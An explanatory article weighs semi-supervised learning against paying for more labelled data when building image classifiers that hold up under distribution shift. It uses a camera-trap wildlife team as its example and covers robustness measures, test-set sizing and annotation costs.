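# Semi-supervised learning or more labelled data: building perception systems that stay accurate in the real world

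## The choice and the terms it uses

A perception system is a program that recognises things in images, sound or sensor data, such as the species in a photograph or the words in a recording. Developers build one by training a model on examples, and its accuracy often drops when the conditions of use differ from those in the examples. The two main remedies are to pay people to label more examples or to train on unlabelled examples with a method that generates its own labels.

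Wildlife monitoring shows the problem. Camera traps are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gathered 57,868 camera-trap photographs from 20 sites in the American Southwest and trained a species classifier on ten of the sites. They tested it on photographs taken on other days at those ten sites, and on photographs from nine sites not used in training. On photographs cropped to the animal, the classifier got 8.14% wrong at the familiar sites and 19.56% wrong at the new ones. On whole photographs, the error rates were 19.06% and 41.04%. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so it probably does not explain the gap. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, a study of British wildlife photographs, attributes the gap largely to the background, because a fixed camera photographs the same scene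 repeatedly and a classifier learns to use the scene as a clue.

Suppose a team owns a classifier like this and is about to monitor new sites. Its memory cards hold far more photographs than its ecologists have had time to sort. It can pay the ecologists to name the animals in several thousand more of them, or pay an engineer to train the classifier on the unsorted ones. A convenient unit for comparing the two is the label equivalent, the number of extra human labels that would give the same gain as a given use of unlabelled data. Improving the classifier with labels alone may be slow. On the curves that Beery and colleagues fitted, a species needed about 10,000 labelled examples to reach the same error rate at new sites that it reached with about 500 at familiar ones. The curves fit the individual species loosely, so the twentyfold difference is rough.

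### Labels, and ways of managing without them

Labelled data are examples paired with the correct answer, which usually comes from a person. Unlabelled data are the same kind of input without answers. *Self-Training*, a survey of that method by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), uses *m* for the number of labelled pairs, each an input *x* and an answer *y*, and *u* for the number of unlabelled inputs. In the classic case, *u* is far larger than *m*. Supervised learning trains on the pairs alone. The supervised baseline is a model trained this way and tuned as much as its rivals. Unlabelled data are worth using only if a model trained with them beats this baseline.

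Semi-supervised learning trains a model for one task on labelled and unlabelled examples together. It relies on what Amini and colleagues call the smoothness assumption, which is that two examples in the same crowded region of the data should have the same label. If photographs of badgers mostly resemble other photographs of badgers, the unlabelled ones help to show the boundary between badgers and foxes, and a few labels are enough to name each group. If the groups in the data do not match the labels the team wants, unlabelled examples may not help.

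Self-training is one of the earliest semi-supervised methods. A model called the teacher learns from the labelled examples and then labels the unlabelled ones, usually keeping only the labels in which it has high confidence. A model called the student treats these machine labels, known as pseudo-labels, as correct and trains on them together with the human labels. Many recent versions add consistency training, which pushes a model to give the same answer to differently altered versions of one input, such as a photograph and a cropped, darkened copy of it.

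In self-supervised pre-training, a model learns from unlabelled data before it is given any task labels. It solves an artificial task whose answers come from the data itself. *Better Self-training for Image Classification through Self-supervision* (2021) gives the example of detecting whether an image has been rotated, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists others, such as filling in a missing part of a picture or restoring its colours. The model learns general visual features from these tasks without using species names, and later training on labelled photographs teaches it to connect those features with the names. Researchers abbreviate both semi-supervised and self-supervised learning to SSL, which makes papers easy to misread. The letters stand for semi-supervised learning in *Better Self-training for Image Classification through Self-supervision* and for self-supervised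 learning in *DINOv3*.

Weak labels are text or other information that people attached to data for their own purposes, such as web captions or hashtags. In *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the hashtags on about 3.6 billion public Instagram images. The tag "#cat" usually describes the picture but "#repost" does not, and people leave much of what a picture contains untagged. Singh and colleagues describe a trade-off in which manual labels carry a strong signal but take time to produce. Self-supervised training extends easily to billions of images but gets hardly any information about what they mean. Hashtags fall between the two because they are noisy but meaningful and plentiful.

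Camera-trap archives contain weak labels too. A camera fires a burst of frames, and an ecologist may enter one species for the whole burst even if the animal left before the last frame. These weak labels come from a person, unlike pseudo-labels, which a model generates.

### Source and target

The source domain is the set of conditions the labelled training data come from, and the target domain is the set of conditions the system will be used in. For the wildlife team, the source is the sites whose photographs its ecologists have sorted, and the target is the new sites.

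A domain can be a period of time as well as a place, so source and target can be images from the same camera in different seasons. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, divided the records of 546 camera traps into successive intervals of about a month or longer. Backgrounds and species both shifted markedly between intervals at the same camera, and models trained on a camera's earlier images often did worse on its later ones than they had before that training.

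Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which training and test conditions differ as they do in practice. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added unlabelled data to eight of them and sorted the data into four types of domain. The camera-trap dataset divides like this:

| Domain | Cameras | Labelled photographs | Unlabelled photographs | Use |
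|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 243 | 129,809 | none | Training |
| Extra | 3,215 | none | 819,120 | Training, for methods that can use unlabelled data |
| Validation | 32 | 14,961 | none | Choosing a method's settings |
| Target | 48 | 42,791 | none | Final test |

Another 15,468 labelled photographs, taken by the source cameras on other days, are used to measure performance at familiar sites. Even with 243 cameras to learn from, the baseline of Koh and colleagues had a macro F1 of 47.0 at familiar sites and 31.0 at the target sites. Macro F1 scores each species on both missed animals and false identifications, then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

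### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use. Write *p*(*x*, *y*) for the probability of meeting input *x* together with answer *y* in the source, and *q*(*x*, *y*) for the same probability in the target. Either one factors in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*)

The standard types differ in which factor changes, as in the formulas of *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

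In covariate shift, the inputs change, so *q*(*x*) differs from *p*(*x*), but a given input keeps the same answer. For example, the colours of stained tissue slides vary between hospitals, but a pathologist would still call the same tissue a tumour.

In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the classes occur in different proportions, so *q*(*y*) differs from *p*(*y*), but each class looks the same. For example, a coyote looks much the same at two sites but may be the most common animal at the first and rare at the second. A classifier that has learned the proportions at the first site will tend to guess "coyote" too often at the second. Beery and colleagues found that each of their sites had its own mix of species.

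Subpopulation shift is a change in the shares of the groups that make up the data, all of which are present in training. One of the WILDS datasets, made up of satellite images to be classified by building type or land use, has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Koh and colleagues report 55.3% accuracy on test images from the Americas and 32.8% on those from Africa. A team that will work mainly in Africa should expect something close to the lower figure, whatever the average over all regions.

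New classes are those that appear in the target but not in the source. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes a camera-trap contest that tested classifiers in a new region, with some species absent from training. Fergus gives the British example of muntjac, a small non-native deer. DeepFaune, a classifier of European animals from a French-led consortium, has no label for muntjac, so it cannot identify one correctly however clear the photograph. A system in the field ought to flag such an animal as unknown, and *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a Japanese camera-trap benchmark, tests for this. Self-training alone will not add the missing label, because the teacher model can assign only the labels it already has.

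Real shifts mix these types. The lighting, camera angle and vegetation differ from one camera trap to the next, as does the proportion of each species, and sometimes an unfamiliar species appears.

### More of the same, or something different

A team that decides to buy labels must also choose which photographs to label. It can label more photographs from sites already in the training set, which adds quantity, or photographs from new sites, which adds variety.

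In camera-trap studies, increasing the number of training images alone has improved accuracy little. Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half and all of the images from each of ten training sites, and accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Fergus adapted an existing classifier to 28 British classes, using either 42,719 cropped animals from a large archive or a random tenth of them, and tested it on photographs from a separate citizen-science project. Accuracy was 87.9% with the full set and 88.7% with the tenth, a difference within the variation between training runs. The random tenth probably still covered most of the sites, so the experiment reduced the quantity of data without much reducing its variety.

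The evidence for variety is more mixed. Beery and colleagues found that performance at new sites stayed stable as they increased the number of training sites from two to ten, and they expected the gap to narrow only with many more than ten. Labels from the target itself can help much more. Koh and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on 302,436 small patches of tissue from three hospitals and tested it at another hospital, chosen because its slides looked the most different. They then moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set, which added roughly 5,000 patches, less than 2% of the total. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 9.8 points, but each figure is an average over ten runs, so a gain of almost twelve points is unlikely to be chance.

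The origin of unlabelled data matters too. The wildlife team might have unsorted photographs from its old sites, from the new sites, or from other people's cameras elsewhere. It has unlabelled target data only if its cameras are already running at the new sites, in which case it just needs to collect the memory cards. The WILDS datasets differ in this respect. The tumour dataset includes 600,030 unlabelled patches from the target hospital, while the camera-trap dataset has unlabelled photographs from thousands of other cameras but none from the target sites. A method may therefore do well on the tumour slides and fail on the animal photographs without the results contradicting each other. Much of the evidence comparing labels with unlabelled data depends on which kind of shift a study involved and where its labelled and unlabelled examples came from.

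### How the question arose

For most of the 2010s the standard answer was more labels. ImageNet, whose standard training set has 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, set off the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012. By 2017 Google researchers were training on JFT, a private collection of 300 million labelled images. Hand labelling could not keep up with the demand, and *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) used billions of Instagram images with their hashtags as labels. Self-training reached a similar scale soon after. As Siméoni and colleagues recount, Yalniz and colleagues in 2019 used a model trained on ImageNet to pseudo-label unlabelled images, then trained larger networks on them, and in 2020 the self-training method Noisy Student used JFT images without their labels. Next came general pre-trained models, which are trained on a very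 large general dataset and which a team then adapts to its own task. They have reduced the number of labels a team needs to start, but they have not settled the choice between semi-supervised learning and more labelled data. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a model pre-trained on biological images and text, at their 546 camera traps without any local training. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of them and was between 50% and 80% at another 162.

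## Measuring robustness before choosing

The wildlife team cannot tell whether labels or semi-supervised learning is better value until it can measure accuracy at the new sites, so the first labels to buy are a test set of photographs from those sites. Accuracy at the old sites is a poor substitute. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing from pools of 20 to 240 candidate models for several WILDS datasets. Models picked by accuracy on source data fell short of the best candidate on the target data by 9.8 points for the camera-trap dataset and 4.3 for the tumour dataset. Models picked using 100 randomly chosen target labels fell short by 1.4 and 0.5 points on average. These are hard cases, because Kay and colleagues kept only the WILDS datasets on which ordinary validation chose a model more than a point below the best.

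Unlabelled photographs from the new sites cannot replace the test either, because they are compatible with many different sets of correct answers. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) formalises this point. If the shift can take any form, source labels and unlabelled target inputs do not determine how a classifier's scores behave on each true class in the target, but a labelled target sample does. Some methods estimate accuracy from a model's confidence on unlabelled data, but Kay and colleagues note that many of these estimates track real accuracy badly or even move in the opposite direction. The method in *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a second model to predict accuracy, but that model has to learn from labelled sets on which the accuracy is already known.

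### How large the test set must be

If *n* test photographs are independent random draws and the classifier gets a share *p* of them right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

An accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 photographs has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 2.5 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

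| Labelled test photographs | Margin at 80% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±17.5 |
| 100 | ±7.8 |
| 250 | ±5.0 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 |
| 6,150 | ±1.0 |

*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) gives a higher estimate of nearly 20,000 labels for a one-point margin. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is more cautious than the formula above because it holds whatever the true accuracy is. Both numbers are larger than many teams' entire training sets.

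Camera-trap photographs are not independent samples, since ten frames of one badger provide little more information than one. If frames come in bursts of ten, and success on one frame of a burst has a correlation of 0.5 with success on another, the variance of the accuracy estimate rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. In that case, 1,000 photographs provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but whatever the correlation, the remedy is to label one frame per burst and spread the sample over as many cameras and weeks as possible.

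Rare groups need many more labelled photographs. Suppose polecats appear in 2% of photographs. A random test set of 1,000 contains about 20 of them, which gives a margin of roughly 17 points on polecat accuracy. A five-point margin takes about 250 polecats, and finding them by random sampling means labelling some 12,500 photographs. The theory in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* has the same two parts: the number of labels needed per class grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, and finding each class in a mixed stream takes additional labels. The team can find polecats with less labelling by adding extra photographs that its current classifier identifies as polecats. It must also sample the rest, where the missed polecats are, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Macro F1 gives every class equal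 weight, so noise in the polecat score affects it as much as noise in the score of a common class.

### Comparing two models on few labels

Choosing between two models can require fewer labels than measuring either one precisely, because both can be tested on the same photographs. Suppose model A gets 82% of 1,000 photographs right and model B gets 80%. If each were tested on a separate set of that size, the margin of error on the two-point difference would be about 3.4 points. Now suppose they share a test set, and A alone is right on 60 photographs and B alone on 40. The other 900 do not affect the difference, and the margin falls to about 2.0 points, so A's lead is still borderline. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, derive in general that the number of labels needed rises steeply as the gap in accuracy shrinks, and falls when the models make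 the same mistakes.

A team comparing accuracy can therefore label only the examples on which the candidates disagree. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), labelling every such example settled which candidate was more accurate in all 108 conditions. The same labels did not settle which candidate had the better AUGRC in any condition. AUGRC scores how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

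F1 has this problem too, as the title of *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) indicates. Suppose two badger detectors agree that 20 photographs show badgers. Detector A also picks out ten more, of which four show badgers, and there are no other badgers in the set. If all 20 agreed photographs do show badgers, A has an F1 of 0.89 and B has 0.91. If only ten do, A has 0.64 and B has 0.59. The ranking flips even though the labels on the disputed photographs are the same in both cases. A team that will report macro F1 therefore has to label some of the photographs on which its models agree.

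Kay and colleagues choose which examples to label one at a time. Their method, CODA, uses the candidate models' pooled predictions as provisional answers to estimate which classes each model confuses. It then picks the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. Across 26 tasks, it came within one point of the best model with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 more than 80% of the time. On the camera-trap task, the loss after 100 labels was 0.9 points, against 1.4 for random labelling, but this difference is well within the variation between random runs. CODA can also fail badly. After 100 labels on CoLA, a text dataset with unbalanced classes, it chose a model that gave every example the same answer and was 56 points worse than the best.

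Selective labelling can also favour the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues show that if this bias exceeds the better model's true lead, extra labels only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. Labelling only clear, well-lit photographs could easily introduce such a bias.

Unlabelled target photographs can sharpen a test as well as train a model. Prediction-powered inference, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, combines *L* labelled examples with *U* unlabelled ones. To estimate accuracy, let *z* be 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let *g* be a guess at *z*, such as the classifier's confidence. The estimate is

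λ × (average of *g* over the *U* unlabelled examples) + (average of *z* − λ*g* over the *L* labelled ones)

The second term corrects the errors in the guesses, so for any fixed weight λ the estimate is unbiased even if *g* is badly wrong. With plentiful unlabelled data and the best λ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between *g* and *z*. At *r* = 0.5, 1,000 labels give the same precision as about 1,330 would without the guesses. The formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reduce to the ordinary ones when the guesses carry no information. *No Free Lunch* (2025) identifies a weakness in estimating λ from the data, because the same small labelled sample must then be used to estimate both the quality of the guesses and the accuracy itself.

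Reported gains from a related method are larger. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of several classifiers on 20 to 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. The resulting performance estimates had 5.1 times less error than those from the labels alone. The data were health records, online comments, molecules and text rather than images, and the method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. The wildlife team would therefore need to label a random sample of the new sites' photographs rather than reuse labels from the old sites.

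### Effective and relative robustness

A model can score higher at the new sites because it copes better with the shift, or because it is a better classifier everywhere. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates these two explanations. In its example, one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests but loses 14 points, compared with five for the first.

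To say how large a fall is normal, they use a baseline curve, β. They took 78 standard ImageNet models, trained without extra data or any special technique for robustness, and recorded each one's accuracy on both tests. They converted every accuracy *x* to ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point represents more progress. On that scale the models lie close to a straight line. The fitted line, converted back to percentages, gives β(*x*), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with standard accuracy *x*. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

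ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test. If β were 68% at a standard accuracy of 80% and 79% at 90% (invented values), the first model in the example would have an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −3 points.

Relative robustness compares a model *f*′ that has had some treatment, such as self-training, with the same model *f* without it:

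τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*)

Either measure can mislead on its own. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. On a test of small changes between video frames, these models averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 of relative robustness. Their accuracy dropped less than their standard accuracy predicted, but the training had lowered that standard accuracy so much that they still did worse on the shifted frames than ordinary models. A treatment with positive relative robustness and effective robustness near zero has improved the classifier in general. That gain is useful, but the team might get the same gain from a better model design.

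For a buying decision, τ on the team's own test set matters most, and computing it takes only two models. Effective robustness needs a range of baseline models whose accuracies in the two conditions fall close to a line. The line fitted almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, but less well on a set of 2,530 video frames, perhaps partly because that set is small. Kay and colleagues note that on some other shifts, accuracy in one condition is unrelated, or even negatively related, to accuracy in the other.

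### Artificial corruptions as a substitute test

Adding noise, blur or fake fog to existing labelled photographs creates a shifted test set without collecting or labelling new images. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether such tests are informative. Seven of the conditions were natural shifts, which used unaltered images, including ImageNetV2, objects photographed in varied scenes (ObjectNet), video frames, and pictures that an earlier model had misclassified. Most of the others were artificial, covering 38 types of corruption at five strengths each.

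Robustness to the artificial shifts at most weakly predicted robustness to the natural ones. Among the non-standard models, average robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and only 0.06 on ObjectNet, though it reached 0.5 to 0.65 on the video sets. Robustness to adversarial examples had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. One model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point when the test images had the same alteration, compared with 12 for an ordinary model, but on video frames it lost 18 points and the ordinary model 19. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always help.

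Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, found a more favourable result for models that label every pixel of a street scene. Scores on artificially corrupted images had a correlation of 0.759 with scores on real night, fog, rain and snow. But the scores were not adjusted for what ordinary accuracy predicts, and a model that is better overall will tend to score higher on both tests. The correlation also varied widely by condition, from 0.867 for snow to 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for artificial brightness against real night. Artificial corruptions may help a team discard weak models, but they are not good enough to decide between more labels and unlabelled data.

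### Rules for a fair comparison

Semi-supervised methods have many settings to tune, and a comparison can favour them simply because they were tuned more than the baseline. Oliver and colleagues tested how much of the published advantage came from this. They used the same network for several semi-supervised methods and gave each method, and the supervised baseline, 1,000 tuning trials. The two benchmarks were CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, with 4,000 labels, and SVHN, photographs of house-number digits, with 1,000 labels.

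| Training method | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-Model (consistency training) | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Best semi-supervised combination | 13.13% | 5.35% |

The unlabelled data helped, but much less than earlier work had suggested. The original Π-Model paper reported that CIFAR-10 error fell from 34.85% to 12.36%, a gain of more than 22 points. With an equally tuned baseline, the gain was under four points. Oliver and colleagues also trained a larger, carefully regularised network on the 4,000 labels alone and got 13.4%, about the same as the best semi-supervised result. Training the original network on ImageNet and then fine-tuning it reduced the error further, to 12.09%, although the same approach gave no convincing result on SVHN. The methods are now old and the tests involved no shift between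 training and test images, so the figures are weak evidence about robustness, but they still show that baselines should be tuned as carefully as the methods compared with them.

Validation data, the labelled examples used to choose a method's settings, can give a method a second, hidden advantage. Published studies on SVHN often trained on 1,000 labels and tuned on about 7,000 more, which a team would in practice have used for training. When Oliver and colleagues cut the validation set to 100 labels, a tenth of the training set, they could no longer tell the methods apart, even by comparing them on the same images. The results in the table also relied on large validation sets, so the gains there are probably still overstated. Every label used for tuning should count towards the total a method needs, and the supervised baseline should have the chance to train on the same number.

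The validation photographs should also come from conditions outside the training set. Kay and colleagues point out that research on adapting models to new domains "without labels" often exceeds this budget without saying so, because the successful methods depend on labelled validation data to choose their settings. The wildlife team can follow the WILDS split of Sagawa and colleagues by setting aside a few old sites for tuning and keeping its labelled photographs from the new sites for the final comparison. If it tunes on the new sites instead, it should split them by camera so that no background appears in both the tuning and test photographs.

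## What labelled and unlabelled data cost

The wildlife team needs labels for training, tuning and testing. The price of each label depends mainly on how long it takes to make and how much the labeller earns. The simplest label is an image tag, which names what a photograph shows. A box is a rectangle around one object, and a pixel mask traces the object's outline. In laser-scan data, people draw boxes in three dimensions.

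### How long a label takes

Choosing a class for an object that someone has already located takes a second or two. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues hired workers through an Indian crowdsourcing company to relabel four image datasets. On average, a worker took 1.7 to 2.3 seconds to confirm or change the class of a boxed object, and 6.3 to 11.6 seconds to draw or check a box. In *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), people labelling damaged buildings in aerial images took a median of 1.3 to 2.0 seconds per building outline. Harder choices, such as an ecologist telling apart two similar deer in a dark photograph, probably take longer.

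Someone also has to find the objects, and in cluttered scenes this takes longer than drawing the boxes. To label COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes, Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) had eight workers per image list the categories present, which took about 20,000 hours. Eight workers per image then marked every object, which took another 10,000 hours. Outlining the objects took 22 hours per thousand, or about 55,000 hours for all 2.5 million. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) converts these totals to 43 seconds per object for finding and 79 for outlining, and estimates that a box would have taken 7 seconds. An outline therefore takes about eleven times as long to draw as a box, but only 2.4 times as long when finding the object is included.

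Labelling every pixel of a scene takes far longer than drawing rough polygons. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016), labelling and checking one street photograph took more than 1.5 hours on average, while rough polygons for the same kind of scene took under 7 minutes. *MUSES* (2024), a dataset of 2,500 driving images taken in difficult conditions, took 11,827 hours to label, or about five hours an image. Checking took up 44% to 50% of that time, depending on how hard the image was. Correcting a model's draft can be much quicker than labelling from scratch. In *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026), it saved an average of 78% of the time on microscope images of steel.

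A laser scanner records a cloud of points in space. In *Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (2026), annotators box an object in this cloud by sketching a rough 3D box, adjusting it in three flat views, and checking it against a camera image. In *ToosiCubix* (2025), boxing a vehicle took 67 to 70 seconds, although annotators worked from camera images alone. Labelling a whole stretch of road at once can be much more efficient. For *KITTI-360* (2021), annotators took about three hours to label a 3D scene covering some 240 video frames, or about 45 seconds per frame.

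In medicine, the specialist's wage is the main expense of labelling. Al-Hamadani (2025), in *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?*, a cost study of object detection, puts radiologists at $150 to $300 an hour and crowd workers at $15 to $30. The study prices a bounding box drawn by an expert at $1.00, which would pay for 12 to 24 seconds of a radiologist's time. A scan that takes five minutes to read and mark would cost $12.50 to $25 without a second opinion.

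The table converts these times into labour costs, using the radiologist's rate for the medical scan and the crowd-worker rate for everything else. The five minutes for the scan is an assumption.

| Label | Time | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Class of an object already boxed | 2 seconds | $0.01–0.02 |
| Box, object already found | 7 seconds | $0.03–0.06 |
| Box, including finding the object | 50 seconds | $0.21–0.42 |
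| Pixel mask, including finding the object | 122 seconds | $0.51–1.02 |
| 3D box around a vehicle | 70 seconds | $0.29–0.58 |
| Every pixel of a street photograph | 1.5 hours | $22.50–45 |
| Medical scan read by a radiologist | 5 minutes | $12.50–25 |

### What suppliers charge

Suppliers advertise lower prices than these. Roboflow, which sells image-recognition tools, lists starting prices of $0.05 for a tag, $0.10 for a box and $0.20 for a polygon, on top of a subscription, in *Save time with Managed Labeling*. A 2026 price survey by BasicAI, which also sells labelling, found boxes advertised at $0.015 to $0.10. Low wages probably explain much of the difference. Penquitt and colleagues paid €4.50 an hour, a rate they describe as competitive locally. At that wage, a box that takes 50 seconds costs about €0.06. Their 5,000 hours of labelling cost €22,500.

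Teams could also hire workers directly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that Lin and colleagues used, until it closed on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists payments starting at $0.012 per worker for a tag, $0.036 for a box task and $0.84 for a segmentation task. By default, AWS assigned three workers to each image for tags and segmentation and five for boxes, so workers' pay came to at least about $0.04 per image for tags, $0.18 for boxes and $2.52 for segmentation. AWS also stopped accepting new customers for its labelling service, Ground Truth, on July 30, 2026, according to its *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. A team starting now will have to use a labelling company or its own staff.

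### The annotation cost formula

Al-Hamadani estimates the cost of labelling for an object detector as

categories × images per category × boxes per image × price per box × overhead

The main example has 100 categories, 100 images of each and three boxes per image, at $0.30 a box. The overhead factor of 1.20 covers 15% for quality control and 5% for platform fees:

100 × 100 × 3 × $0.30 × 1.20 = $10,800

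The bill is proportional to each factor, so it would be $3,600 at $0.10 a box and $36,000 at $1.00.

A team should calculate this cost itself, because some of the study's totals do not follow from the formula. For a wildlife project with 50 species, Al-Hamadani gives a cost of $18,000 at $0.30 a box, but the formula gives $5,400. The $18,000 figure would be correct at $1.00 a box.

A team that needs only species names doesn't need boxes. At Roboflow's price for a tag, labelling 100 photographs of each of 50 species would cost $300 including the same overhead, assuming the team already knows which photographs show which species. If only 2% of photographs showed polecats, finding 100 polecat photographs by random sampling would cost about $250 in tags before overhead.

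### The break-even against a zero-shot model

Al-Hamadani compares the cost of a trained detector with that of a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text and can look for an object that the user describes in words. Using such a model without training it on labelled examples of the task is called zero-shot use. The trained detector, from the widely used YOLO family, costs $11,616 before it processes any images: $10,800 for labels, $316 for training and $500 for hardware. After that, it costs about $0.00004 an image. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 has no upfront cost and charges $0.00025 an image. The two total costs are equal at

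$11,616 / ($0.00025 − $0.00004) ≈ 55.3 million images

That is about 151,500 images a day for a year. Below that volume, the zero-shot model is cheaper but less accurate. On 5,000 COCO images, YOLO scored 91.2% and Gemini 68.5%.

The price assumptions are old, and they come from companies with something to sell. The box prices are from 2023 reports by Scale AI and Appen, which both sell labelling, and the Gemini price is Google's own from October 2024. Al-Hamadani says that it had fallen by 80% in the previous year and advises recalculating annually. The break-even moves a long way when either price changes:

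| Price per box | Model's price per image | Break-even (million images) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $0.00025 | 7.3 |
| $0.10 | $0.00025 | 21.0 |
| $0.30 | $0.00025 | 55.3 |
| $1.00 | $0.00025 | 175.3 |
| $0.30 | $0.01 (GPT-4) | 1.2 |
| $0.30 | $0.00125 | 9.6 |
| $0.30 | $0.0001 | 193.6 |

The study's projections of total cost imply that running the trained detector costs about $0.00035 an image, not $0.00004. That is more than Gemini charges, so on those figures the detector would never break even.

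The accuracy and the price are also based on different amounts of data. The YOLO model that scored 91.2% was trained on COCO's 860,001 boxes, while the $10,800 pays for only 30,000. At the study's own rates, the full set would cost about $310,000, so the comparison does not show what accuracy $10,800 would buy. The calculation is a useful template, but 55 million is not a reliable threshold. The wildlife team is probably far below it in any case. At 10,000 photographs a month, the volume in Al-Hamadani's wildlife example, Gemini would cost $30 a year, so the decision would depend on accuracy.

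### Costs outside the price per label

An overhead of 20% is low for careful work. Annotating faults in 914 generated robot videos for *RoboGaze* (2026) took about 456 hours. Labelling took 245 of those hours, with two people covering every clip, while training and calibration took 49 and settling disagreements took another 49. The total was about 3.7 times as long as one person would have needed to label each clip once. A supplier's price may already include some of this work, so a team should ask how many people will look at each image and who pays for corrections.

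Someone has to write the guidelines before labelling starts. For camera traps, the guidelines would need to cover cases where only a tail is visible or two species share a frame. Changing a rule halfway through can mean relabelling everything done before. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit guidelines for COCO or for KITTI, a driving dataset, and had to work out their own by inspecting the existing labels. Training annotators also takes time, and only about one in three COCO workers passed the training task for outlining objects.

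People disagree even when they follow the same guidelines. When different annotators labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images, they gave 96% of pixels the same label. Penquitt and colleagues collected eleven votes on each object's class, which took 17 to 21 seconds in total per object. They asked for more votes on ambiguous objects, and those with 44 votes took 101 to 114 seconds each. The hardest examples can therefore take five or six times as long to label as the average, and they may be the ones a team most wants.

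Finished datasets still contain labelling errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, had people check them, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked, but the error rate is larger than many of the gains a team might want to measure.

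The number of errors in a dataset also depends on the labelling guidelines. Penquitt and colleagues found 22,710 objects missing from KITTI's labels, equal to 57% of the original total. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall that at least 80% of annotators agreed on, the number fell to 961, or 2.4%. Many of the others were small or lay in areas deliberately excluded from the original labelling.

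Some errors come from the labelling method, so even careful annotators make them. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one in laser-scan data. A rotating scanner may detect a car at any point in a 100-millisecond interval, but the dataset treats every box in the scan as if it showed the same moment. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the laser hits it 35 milliseconds before that moment, its box will be about a metre out of place.

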